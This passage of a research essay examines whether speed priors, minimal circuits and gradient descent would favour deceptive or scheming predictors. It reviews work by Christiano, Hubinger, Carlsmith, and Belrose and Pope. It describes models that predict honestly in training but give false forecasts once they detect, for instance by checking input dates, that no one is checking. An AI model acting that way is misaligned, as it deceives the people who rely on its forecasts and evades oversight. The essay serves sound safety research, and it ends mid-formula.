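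The universal prior gives some weight to every program, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. The limit on its operations already excludes civilizations that evolve in simulated worlds. A limit on size also affects direct predictors. Suppose a network can store 2 × 10^12 bits, and the best direct predictor of its training data needs 10^13. That predictor doesn't fit, so the network has to use a cruder one or work some things out as it goes along. The limit removes the agents of the original argument but could make a compact reasoner more useful. (Whether deliberately favoring fast or small computations would help is a separate question.)

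The choice of architecture matters more than the choice of universal machine. Translating a program from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed length, and the original argument relies on a similar indirect step through a simpler world. If Bushnaq's second conjecture held for some architecture, a network could also predict indirectly with a fixed penalty. Otherwise, the penalty might be much larger, or predicting this way might be impossible. In the experiments with Boolean functions, spreading the initial weights more widely was enough to change the bias substantially. A finding that one architecture rarely produces inner reasoners might therefore not hold for another.

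Training also produces one network instead of a weighted average of hypotheses, which changes how a malign hypothesis can do harm. Suppose a direct predictor gives a dam a 99% chance of failing, and a malign hypothesis gives it 1%. If the malign hypothesis has 10% of the weight, the ideal predictor's forecast is about 89%, which is still high enough to alarm the engineers. Now suppose that 10% of training runs produce a network that behaves like the malign hypothesis. Nine developers out of ten would get a forecast of 99%, and the tenth would get 1%. The average is still about 89%, but the tenth developer has only the malign network's forecast, with no others to offset it.

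### What can "dominated by" mean for a single network?

When people say that malign hypotheses dominate the universal prior, they mean that most of the probability weight ends up on those hypotheses. A single trained network doesn't assign probability weights to rival parameter settings, so "dominate" must mean something else when applied to a network.

It could refer to the range of networks that training might have produced. If developers repeated the training with different random starting weights and most of the resulting networks contained a malign reasoner, such reasoners would dominate that method's outcomes. Mingard and colleagues' 1,000 runs estimate a distribution of this kind, although for the complexity of small Boolean functions. The distribution differs from the share of volume in singular learning theory because gradient descent may reach some regions more easily than others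 of the same size.

The phrase could also refer to what produces a single network's output. A network can combine many small mechanisms that each influence its prediction. One of them might be a malign reasoner that has little effect on most tokens. It would dominate a particular prediction if removing it changed that prediction substantially. The reasoner could then dominate in rare cases where predictions go unchecked, while ordinary pattern matching dominates everywhere else.

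Finally, a network with one setting of the weights can compute something like a weighted average over hypotheses. If a document could be a news report or a short story, a language model may take both possibilities into account and shift toward one as it reads more. A network trained perfectly by Grau-Moya and colleagues' method would average over programs in this way. Malign hypotheses could then dominate the average in nearly the way the original argument describes, if they fit within the network's computing budget. The developers would have a single set of weights to inspect, with no explicit list of hypotheses.

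The difference between averaging and training also affects what happens after a deliberately false forecast. In the dam example, if the dam fails, Bayes' rule cuts the malign hypothesis's weight from 10% to about 0.1%, so the direct predictor largely determines later forecasts. A network that gave the wrong forecast has no separate direct predictor to replace it. If the developers train it on the outcome, gradient descent changes the network weights that produced the error. The result could be an honest predictor, or the same reasoner with a better idea of when people check its forecasts. If they have stopped training it, as developers often do once a network is in use, its weights don't change.

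## Would favouring fast or small computations exclude malign hypotheses?

The universal prior gives weight to simulated worlds because it ignores running time, so an obvious remedy is a speed prior, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2000, long before the malign-prior debate began. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he suggested that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

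### A logarithmic penalty

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give a program of length ℓ that takes t steps to print the data a weight of

2^(−ℓ) / t.

In bits, the program's total cost is ℓ + log₂ t. Doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the length. (Schmidhuber's original version is roughly 2^(−2ℓ) / t, which counts the length twice.)

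This penalty grows very slowly. A program that performed 10^120 steps, Lloyd's limit for everything our universe can have computed so far, would lose only log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits. A program that stops after a million steps loses about 20. Xu estimates that a program specifying the agents' world would be 80 to 8,000 bits long, so the penalty for simulating a universe is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the malign hypothesis was ahead before the penalty. Once the agents' world has run for 10^120 steps, giving the agents another 10^120 steps to think adds only one bit to the penalty.

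The penalty also applies to direct predictors. The shortest of these may simulate our universe from its beginning, in which case it loses about as many bits as the malign hypothesis. Faster direct predictors exist, but Christiano argued in his exchange with Cohen that they are long, because they must include all the approximations that make fast prediction possible. Suppose the laws of physics take 2,000 bits to write down and a fast approximation takes 100,000. Agents with enough time could derive the approximation from the laws. This would save 98,000 bits, and the logarithmic penalty would offset only a few hundred of them.

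Cohen replied that a program could search for the approximation without containing any agents. Christiano doubted that such a search would be both as short and as fast as one carried out by agents. Cohen also expected agents to be slow, since they run their algorithms inside a simulated world. He was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that the slowdown would be egregious. But under a logarithmic penalty, doubling the running time adds only one bit, and a thousandfold slowdown adds about ten.

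Filan and colleagues prove that everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total prior probability of at most 1/t. For 10^120 steps, that bound is 10^(−120). However, a 100,000-bit direct predictor starts with far less weight than this, only 2^(−100,000), so slow programs could still have most of the weight after the prior is updated on the data.

The other result is that, as the data grow without limit, programs that become ever slower relative to the fastest ones contribute a share that shrinks to zero. The proof bounds that share by 2^ℓ times the ratio of the fast running time to the slow one, where ℓ is the length of a fast program that fits the data. If ℓ is 1,000 bits, the slow programs must be about 10^301 times slower before the bound excludes anything.

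If a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the data, a predictor using Filan and colleagues' speed prior makes a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data. As with the ideal predictor, this limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. nostalgebraist's objection that practical users would prefer a prior favoring fast programs therefore works only if that prior penalizes slow programs more steeply than this one does.

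### Steeper penalties

A prior could instead penalise each step by a fixed fraction of a bit, or exclude every program above a certain running time and leave the others unaffected. The table compares the three rules, using an arbitrary penalty of 10^(−10) bits per step and a limit of 2 × 10^17 steps, about as many as a network with 10^12 parameters performs over 100,000 tokens.

| Steps | Logarithmic penalty | Proportional penalty | Hard limit |
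|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 20 bits | 0.0001 bits | no penalty |
| 10^15 | 50 bits | 100,000 bits | no penalty |
| 10^20 | 66 bits | 10^10 bits | excluded |
| 10^120 | 399 bits | 10^110 bits | excluded |

Both steeper rules exclude the simulated universe, however short its program is, but they treat a compact inner reasoner differently. The earlier planner, which used 10^15 operations to examine a million options, incurs no penalty under the hard limit but loses 100,000 bits under the proportional penalty. If its better prior saved 150,000 bits compared with a much faster direct predictor, it would still be ahead by 50,000 bits. If the penalty per step were doubled, it would be behind by 50,000 bits.

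Someone therefore has to choose how heavily the prior penalizes computation time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, sets out arguments on both sides in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He objects that showing that some speed prior would favor honest predictors helps little if nobody knows how to find that prior.

A heavy penalty on computation time also damages ordinary generalization. In Hubinger's example, a predictor learns to model spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, the spheres mostly collide with their neighbors. A short program would use one general rule and check every pair for collisions, which means 499,500 checks for 1,000 spheres. Checking only each sphere's ten nearest neighbors takes about 5,000 checks, so a speed prior favors it, but the predictions fail once the spheres start to mix. If the penalty is heavy enough, the winning program is a lookup table,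 a stored list of inputs and answers that gives no useful prediction for any other input. Neither failure involves an agent, so a developer who penalized time heavily enough to exclude inner reasoners might still get false predictions in unchecked cases.

### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Penalizing the number of gates in a circuit penalizes length and time together, without having to choose how to weigh one against the other. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. It has no loops, so each gate works once per input and a calculation of a billion steps needs roughly a billion gates. The number of gates is also a kind of description length, because a circuit that stores a large table has to contain all of it, even if each input needs only one entry.

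In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a malign agent. He was fairly convinced that such agents were a real problem for Solomonoff induction and blamed "too much compute". He suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid them, because a smaller circuit could leave out an agent's deliberation about whether to predict well.

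This intuition is hard to prove. The most natural method would be to find a procedure that turns a circuit containing an agent into a smaller circuit without one. But the agent's deliberation could be entangled with the useful calculation, or even scrambled by cryptographic methods, so that no efficient procedure can separate them. One commenter correctly pointed out that the procedure needn't be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. Without an efficient procedure, though, a proof would have to show this in some less natural way.

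Another commenter described an agent that a minimal circuit might well contain. The example was the smallest circuit that does as well as humans at leaving descendants in some range of environments. Working out from first principles which actions lead to more descendants would take many gates. The circuit could use fewer gates by pursuing food and allies for their own sake, and it would keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that this was important. His intuition covers only agents that perform well as a means to some other end. He thought agents that value the means to good performance were much more likely to arise, but also much easier to deal with.

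The data can also contain an adversary. A circuit that has to predict an opponent's moves in a game may need to represent the opponent, including any plan to play differently after training. A smaller circuit that left the opponent out would predict badly. This case is less troubling as an example of a malign prior, because the opponent comes from the world and not from a bias in the prior.

### Hubinger's construction

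*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which Hubinger wrote in 2019 while at OpenAI, argues that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes. The argument uses a family of tasks in which a circuit receives a few labeled images and has to classify a new one, with categories that differ from task to task. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit reaching a given average score across these tasks works by searching for a model that fits the labeled examples and then running that model on the new image. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive model on at least one task.

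He then merges the family into a single task. Each round begins in one of the original tasks, chosen uniformly at random, and stays in that task throughout. A circuit's average score on the merged task equals its average score on the family, so the smallest circuit that meets the standard is the same for both. By assumption, this circuit searches, and when the round uses the bad task, it finds and runs a deceptive model. The merged task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

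(Hubinger states this for tasks with states, actions and rewards. For a predictor, the action would be a forecast and the reward its log score.)

A minimal circuit could run a wasteful model because only the circuit's total size has to be minimal, including the gates that do the searching. Suppose an honest model takes a million gates to run, but its description is long, so finding it takes 10^12 gates. A deceptive model takes ten million gates to run but only 10^9 to find, because its description is short. The circuit that finds and runs the deceptive model is about a thousand times smaller, even though the model itself is ten times larger. Penalizing the size of the outer circuit doesn't make the inner search penalize the size of the model it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee.

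A commenter noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any other property a circuit might have. It doesn't use the assumption about searching either. It assumes only that there is a family of tasks whose minimal circuit has the property on at least one task. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a family of one, so the two statements are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, but said that the story about search makes the assumptions plausible for deception, and that he would be less confident of them for other properties.

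This seems to limit what the proof contributes. It usefully shows that merging tasks can't remove deception, but it assumes that the inner search finds a deceptive model, and whether gradient descent does so is close to what we want to know. Readers who doubt that learning procedures produce deceptive predictors have no reason to grant this assumption, though those who already believe it can learn from the proof that preferring small circuits wouldn't necessarily help. Hubinger notes that the example doesn't straightforwardly extend to real machine learning.

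The definition of deception is also broad, covering any harmful failure to generalize that resembles pursuit of the wrong aim. Hubinger grants that his minimal circuit is in a sense trying to do the right thing, since it runs the best model it could find with little computation. The circuit as a whole may have no hidden aim, and the danger comes from a model it builds while running.

### Would a minimal circuit need to learn?

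A critic of the argument asked why the smallest circuit would search. People train image classifiers because they can't write one by hand, but the smallest circuit for a task exists whether or not anyone could write it. If removing unnecessary computation removes deliberation about whether to cooperate, it should also replace a search with its result. The circuit could identify its task and run a stored solution.

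Hubinger answers that stored solutions take up gates. If each solution takes a million gates and a general learning procedure takes 10^12, storing the solutions takes fewer gates only when the family has under a million tasks. For a billion tasks, storage would take 10^15 gates, a thousand times as many as learning. His example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. With enough different functions, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent.

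The critic accepted that a table would lose on a large enough family of problems, but expected the winner to be a collection of good shortcuts that solve each problem fairly directly. Learning is needed when one doesn't know enough to write the shortcuts down. It is therefore unclear whether the assumption about search holds for the tasks that matter. Shortcuts can work when problems share structure. When problems differ unpredictably, such as by using new categories in every round, the circuit has to extract information from the examples it receives, but this needn't involve a search over models that could have aims of their own.

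According to a later analysis of the argument, the answer depends on whether size counts as well as running time. As the number of tasks grows, the length of a lookup table grows in proportion, but the time needed to find an entry grows only logarithmically. A program can read one entry and ignore the rest, whereas a circuit has to include gates for the entire table. A table would always be favoured over learning if only running time counted, but learning is eventually favoured if size counts too. Hubinger's argument is therefore more plausible for minimal circuits than for the fastest programs, although people often treat the two as the same.

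Training could also favor inner searches that find fast models, if it penalizes all the computation in a forecast, including the computation used to run whatever the search produces. In the example above, the order would reverse if each gate used to run a model were penalized 200,000 times as heavily as a gate used to find one, but ordinary circuit size counts both kinds of gate equally.

Christiano found Hubinger's argument against his original conjecture reasonably convincing. He then asked whether the search for small circuits itself causes the deception, or whether the deception comes from a second, unsafe search inside the resulting network. Even if developers found a competitive and safe way to search, the trained network might still run an unsafe search of its own and base a forecast on the result. But if the people judging the forecast knew why the safe method was better, they would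 prefer forecasts that came from it, and training would push the network towards searching safely too. Christiano thought it totally unclear whether this could work for penalties on computation, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't end research on them.

### How much computation does deception waste?

The case for penalizing computation depends on how much more of it a deceptive predictor uses than an honest one. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that penalizing the computation used during training would disfavor deceptive programs because, unlike honest predictors, they have to work out that predicting well serves their purposes.

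*Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that memory weakens this argument. If a program can store the conclusion that it should predict well, it only has to look that conclusion up. It must still check whether a lie would go unnoticed in the present case. That check could be elaborate, or as simple as comparing a date in the input with the latest date seen in training, which takes a few dozen gates. In a network with billions of parameters, a penalty sensitive enough to remove a few dozen gates would also remove much useful knowledge about rare facts.

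The difference may be larger between the honest and instrumental policies in Christiano's example of the network that answers questions about Alice. The instrumental policy might have to simulate a person's whole understanding of the situation for each question, while the honest policy can reuse what the network has already worked out about Alice. In a later report on this problem, Christiano and his coauthors were more hopeful about penalizing computation time than about their earlier ideas. They thought a clever choice of training data might give the honest policy a large enough computational advantage for training to select it, but left this for further research.

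Hubinger is more skeptical. A highly capable network's model of the world might be far larger than any person's, so translating from it could take more computation than imitating a person. Even if the honest policy were faster, it might need a much longer description, and any prior that avoids lookup tables must also penalize description length. His objection applies to the worst case, in which the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, and nobody knows how complicated it would be for a real network.

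### Does gradient descent select for inner search?

Hubinger's construction assumes that search, which means evaluating many candidates and returning the best one, is the most efficient way to solve some tasks. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes this for modern networks. People usually expect search because describing how to look for a good answer can take less space than describing the answer. But this compression relies on ignoring how much computation the search needs. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles the items until they are in order. For ten items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while a slightly longer program finishes in a few dozen comparisons.

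A network has fixed limits on computation and memory for each prediction. In the post's example, these are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Operations used to evaluate candidates can't be used to improve a direct calculation, and gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this. The trained network might therefore be a large collection of rules of thumb.

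On this view, evolution is a weaker precedent because a genome is small compared with the brain it builds, so evolution had to compress. Developers, by contrast, give networks more parameters than they need to fit the data. Training might still produce search where shortcuts are rare, according to the post, such as in finding a way through randomly generated mazes. The post's argument doesn't cover other kinds of goal-directed behavior, such as that of a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives.

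In the comments, John Wentworth objected to the narrow definition of "search". He uses the word for any general method that takes in an objective and returns a plan that does well by it. He noted that people solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and directly evaluate very few complete solutions. The author agreed with this description but wouldn't call it search. Wentworth's sense is the relevant one for the malign-prior argument, because an inner reasoner has to work out which predictions serve its aim, and it could do so with rules of thumb as easily as with a long list of candidates.

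DeepMind's AlphaZero can examine tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a chess move. The post's author thinks it very unlikely that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, compares many possibilities in this way. Both systems pursue victory effectively, which shows that competent pursuit of a goal doesn't require explicit enumeration. However, training them to win gave them a reason to pursue victory that a text predictor lacks.

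The argument weakens one of the assumptions behind Hubinger's construction, but the post is about what training usually produces. Hubinger asks whether penalizing computation could rule out deception in every case, and deceptive minimal circuits could exist for some tasks even if gradient descent rarely finds anything like them.

### What does training actually penalize?

Neither a speed prior nor a count of gates describes how developers train networks. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that it isn't clear how directly these ideas apply to training. One way to find out is to look at what raises the loss.

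A forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into a prediction, takes the same number of operations in a standard network whatever the values of the weights. (Some networks activate only part of themselves for each token, but that part is usually a fixed size.) Training therefore imposes the hard limit in the table but does not directly penalize computation below it. A malign reasoner that fits in otherwise idle neurons does not increase the running time.

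Limited capacity can still penalise the reasoner. If it occupies 5% of the neurons and the network could use them to store facts that reduce the loss, training creates pressure to reuse them. The penalty depends on how much those facts would reduce the loss. It could be close to zero in a network with spare capacity, so making networks larger weakens this protection.

A transformer also applies the same weights at every token, so it can run a stored mechanism 100,000 times in a 100,000-token document without any more parameters. A minimal circuit would need a separate copy of the gates for each run. Sharing weights therefore makes a network more like a short program with a loop. Christiano thought his question about minimal circuits had little importance in itself because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, as weight sharing does.

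Many developers add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. Each update shrinks every weight slightly, which is similar to adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Weights that don't help reduce the loss shrink towards zero, so weight decay could remove a mechanism that has no effect during training. It would be less likely to remove an inner reasoner that produces accurate forecasts, because shrinking the reasoner's weights would raise the loss.

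The sum of squared weights is a poor measure of circuit size. Suppose one neuron passes on a signal through a connection with a weight of 10, which adds 100 to the sum. If a hundred neurons already carry copies of the signal, each could pass it on through a connection with a weight of 0.1. The total signal would be the same, but the connections would add only 1 to the sum. Weight decay therefore favours the hundred connections, even though a single connection uses fewer parts.

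Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, calculated which weights have the smallest norm in a simplified residual network with no nonlinear steps. In residual networks, which include transformers, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. The rank of a calculation is the number of independent directions it preserves, and nuclear norm is a smoother measure related to rank. In the simplified network, small weights correspond to something between low rank and low nuclear norm. The result implies that, with suitable settings, a full network would be biased towards functions that pass all their information through a narrow bottleneck.

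A function with a narrow bottleneck can still have a large circuit. For example, it could reduce its input to one number and then use a billion gates to scramble it. Conversely, copying a thousand inputs unchanged requires a bottleneck a thousand numbers wide but no gates. So we can't tell from a preference for low rank whether training would keep or remove an agent's deliberation.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) provides the closest link between neural networks and small circuits. It measures a network's complexity by R, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly that weight can affect the output. If R is small, one can delete most of the connections without changing the output much. Keeping on the order of R²/ε² connections is enough to hold the error below ε. The remaining connections can then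 be translated into a circuit of similar size made of AND, OR and NOT gates.

Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction for functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error multiplies the necessary number of gates by more than four. Language models seem to be far inside this range. Jacot converts a published measurement of how their error falls with more data into an exponent of about 18, which means halving the error would take roughly 260,000 (2^18) times as many gates.

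Together, the bounds imply that minimizing R yields a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had a million gates, the guarantee would allow one with 10^12, which leaves ample room for deliberation that the smallest circuit would omit. The guarantee also measures the circuit's error as an average over inputs, so it does little to constrain behavior in rare cases. Moreover, developers don't minimize R. Weight decay uses a different measure, and Jacot leaves for future work a proof that gradient descent would converge to a network with a nearly minimal circuit.

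Jacot's comparison with the universal prior is more useful for assessing the original malign-prior argument. He notes that searching for small circuits works almost as well as searching for short programs, except on tasks where the best program's running time greatly exceeds its length. A simulated universe with agents in it is an extreme case of a short program with a long running time. If training even roughly favours small circuits, it favours the hypotheses in Christiano's 2016 argument much less than the universal prior does.

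Experiments on network size are a reason not to impose a much stronger penalty. As developers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, rises again around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls once more. Hubinger uses this pattern, called double descent, as evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits the data, since its error would be at the peak. One commenter replied that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly affects the number of steps it takes in sequence. Networks with quite different ratios of depth to width can perform about equally well, so developers might be able to limit depth without losing much accuracy.

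### Depth and written-out reasoning

A network's depth limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence. Suppose a text describes 1,000 successive rearrangements of five cups, and the network has to predict where each cup ends up. Tracking the cups one rearrangement at a time takes 1,000 steps. Combining neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the text, while the number of layers stays fixed. Complexity theorists generally expect that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and ordinary numerical precision can solve this problem for texts of every length. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the length would be enough.

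Reusing results from earlier tokens doesn't remove the limit, because a result from layer 60 is available only to the layers above 60. In a network with 100 layers, a chain of internal steps can't span more than 100 layers, however long the document is. A planner could therefore compare a million options in parallel within the network's computation limit, but couldn't consider them one after another, with each step depending on the one before.

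The limit is less strict if the network writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes is fed back in at the first layer, so a 100-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to a million layers in sequence. If the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits to the next pass, and the network has to reconstruct the rest of its intermediate work from the text and its stored results.

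A predictor gets no practice at this from existing text, where it can't write notes to itself, but developers can also train a network to write reasoning that leads to correct answers. If they score only the final answer, extra reasoning up to the maximum length doesn't lower the score, just as extra computation within a forward pass doesn't. If they also subtract a little from the score for every token, the penalty is proportional to time, which is closer to the steep speed priors than anything else in ordinary training. A reasoner that spent 2,000 tokens weighing up whether to be honest would then score lower than one that gave the same answer without them, but the penalty wouldn't apply to weighing up done inside the forward pass.

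## Would training favour a deceptive predictor over an honest one?

Ordinary training does little to penalise a deceptive predictor whose extra computation fits into idle neurons. An honest predictor that makes the same predictions on the training data has the same training loss, so we can't tell from that data which of the two gradient descent would produce.

Hubinger gives a simple example of such a tie in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. A network learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then the researchers swap the colours. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour fit the training data equally well, but they give opposite answers after the swap. According to Hubinger, gradient descent consistently learns the colour rule.

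### What deception adds and what it saves

A direct predictor needs knowledge of the world and a way to turn it into probabilities. A deceptive predictor needs both too, because it has to predict just as well. It also needs an aim that extends beyond the current token, some understanding that accurate predictions during training serve that aim, a way to recognise when its predictions won't be checked, and a way to choose false predictions that would help. Some of this may require little beyond what the network already learns in order to predict. For example, a network that predicts articles about machine learning already represents a good deal about how developers train networks. But recognising unchecked cases and choosing useful false predictions do not improve any predictions on the training data.

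The direct predictor has a clear advantage in this comparison, but the case for deception usually compares a deceptive predictor with an honest network that also contains a reasoner. The honest network might contain one if Christiano is right that an inner reasoner can take fewer bits than a direct predictor. That reasoner needs an aim that makes it predict well. Accurate prediction is one such aim, but almost any long-term aim would also work, as long as the reasoner works out that predicting well now will help it later. A deceptive predictor could therefore save however many bits it takes to specify accurate prediction as the aim.

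That saving has to outweigh all the additions together, and the argument can fail at any of them. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton lists four properties that deceptive alignment requires, starting with goal-directed behaviour.

### The argument from counting

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general argument that we should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. Here, the Xs are networks that behave well in training only as a means to something else.

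Hubinger borrows an analogy from the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal would rather pursue his own studies, but he follows it because he fears hell. All three behave the same way. There is only one way to be Jesus, but there are a few ways to be Luther, who could identify the Bible in slightly different ways. There are a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because fear of hell would make him follow the Bible whatever he preferred to do.

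In a more exact version, Hubinger divides a network into a model of the world, a procedure for working out how to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. He assumes that training is demanding enough for every candidate to understand the world, and what the developers want, equally well, so only their goals differ in complexity. An honest network has to specify the developers' objective, or at least a reliable way of looking it up, while a deceptive network can have the simplest possible long-term goal. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the deceptive network should eventually become the simpler of the two.

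The deceptive network must do some extra reasoning each time it runs, but Hubinger doesn't expect training to penalise this heavily enough to favour the honest one. His best guess is that gradient descent makes networks deceptive by default, but he doesn't know how strongly it favours deception. Developers might overcome a gap of 10 bits fairly easily, while a gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training.

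Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) also relies heavily on counting. It is about whether training would produce schemers, his term for AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. On the strict version of his argument, a wide range of goals can motivate a schemer, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so we should expect training to select a schemer. On the looser version he prefers, there seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still score well, so he gives the possibility substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this reasoning isn't especially principled.

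### How much could a simple aim save?

Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the saving looks small. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program that does the same thing as the network, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, because any parameters saved can help reduce the loss elsewhere.

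He considers a network with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up a million parameters at most, so leaving one out would save about a millionth of the network's capacity. But a deceptive network can't leave out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what the developers want in order to pretend to want it. It could only save parameters on the connection that turns a concept into a goal. Even if the network had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to specify one. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal needs at most about 50 extra parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network.

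Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on how training works. If the network benefits only by using the spare parameters for something else, the benefit is probably negligible. If training weighted solutions as the universal prior does, a saving of 50 bits would favour the shorter solution by about 10^15 to 1. The free-energy formula would also favour the solution with fewer constrained parameters, though a tiny difference in loss could reverse this. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring only if training is much less sensitive to description length than an ideal Bayesian learner.

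Carlsmith also doubts that the goal is the only part that differs. Reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect may require its own parameters, and he considers this extra reasoning more important than the parameters saved by a simpler goal. He also notes that if training selected hard for simple goals, and the path training took didn't affect the result, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal available, such as maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such odd predictions.

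For predictors, the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity may disappear. In other work, Hubinger and his coauthors suggest that minimising next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. An honest reasoner with that goal would be barely more complex than a deceptive one. Carlsmith says he is confused about why this goal should be much simpler than maximising reward within a training episode, but his own figures suggest that neither goal would add much complexity.

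### The comparison with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples without learning a pattern that holds for new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise well, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so far more functions overfit. By this reasoning, we should expect training to find one of them. Since trained networks usually do generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that this kind of argument is flawed.

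Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training problems would, on average, get only about 5,000 of the others right, or 0.005%. Networks do far better than this, so gradient descent does not choose functions at random.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% right, so normal training passed near many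 bad solutions without ending up at one.

Belrose and Pope argue that the case for expecting deception rests on a faulty rule, the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the options are that a network deceives us or doesn't, the rule gives deception a probability of 50%, and dividing honest behaviour into more kinds would lower that figure. They also doubt that networks have a separate component for a goal, which training could fill with any goal at all. A planner general enough to serve any goal takes up capacity that a network could use for the task it is trained on.

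Belrose and Pope also offer some evidence about inductive bias. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a deceptive network has to behave very differently in response to subtle signs that nobody is checking. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning harder to implement. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This evidence seems relevant but weak, because language models routinely give very different answers when one word of a prompt changes. A general tendency to learn smooth functions therefore doesn't prevent sharp changes that reduce the loss.

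In the comments on the essay, Carlsmith defends giving deception some weight when we know little about what training favours. If a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that Bob also played golf, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't tell us much about where he ate. Likewise, Carlsmith wants to know which bias prevents overfitting and whether it also works against scheming. An obvious candidate is a bias towards simple functions, but some people think this would favour schemers.

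Matthew Barnett, another commenter, agreed that both of Carlsmith's counting arguments were weak, but thought that "no evidence" was an overstatement and that it was too early for an estimate as low as 0.1%. He found it more plausible that developers would accidentally reward deception through their choice of data or training methods.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count ways of implementing a function, weighted by the best available description of training's inductive bias. His example is a set of points along a straight line. Only one function is the line, while countless others memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But there are also countless ways to implement the line, because one can add unused code to the shortest program that draws it.

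Bushnaq's way of counting programs that end in junk bits shows how large the difference can be. If every program is 20,000 bits long, one that draws the line in 100 bits has 19,900 free bits and therefore 2^19,900 versions. Memorising 1,000 points at 10 bits each might take 10,100 bits, which leaves only 2^9,900 versions, including every way of using the free bits to determine what happens elsewhere. The line has 2^10,000 times as many versions, so a weighted count predicts that the learner will generalise.

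The same reasoning applies to goals. One commenter compared a deceptive network to a program that reads its goal from whatever random bits are in memory. Leaving the goal unspecified makes the program shorter and lets many different goals work. The counting and simplicity arguments are therefore two descriptions of the same advantage, so we can't treat them as separate evidence.

We can write the comparison as follows, leaving out everything that an honest reasoner and a deceptive one share:

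deceptive reasoner: S + A bits; honest reasoner: G bits.

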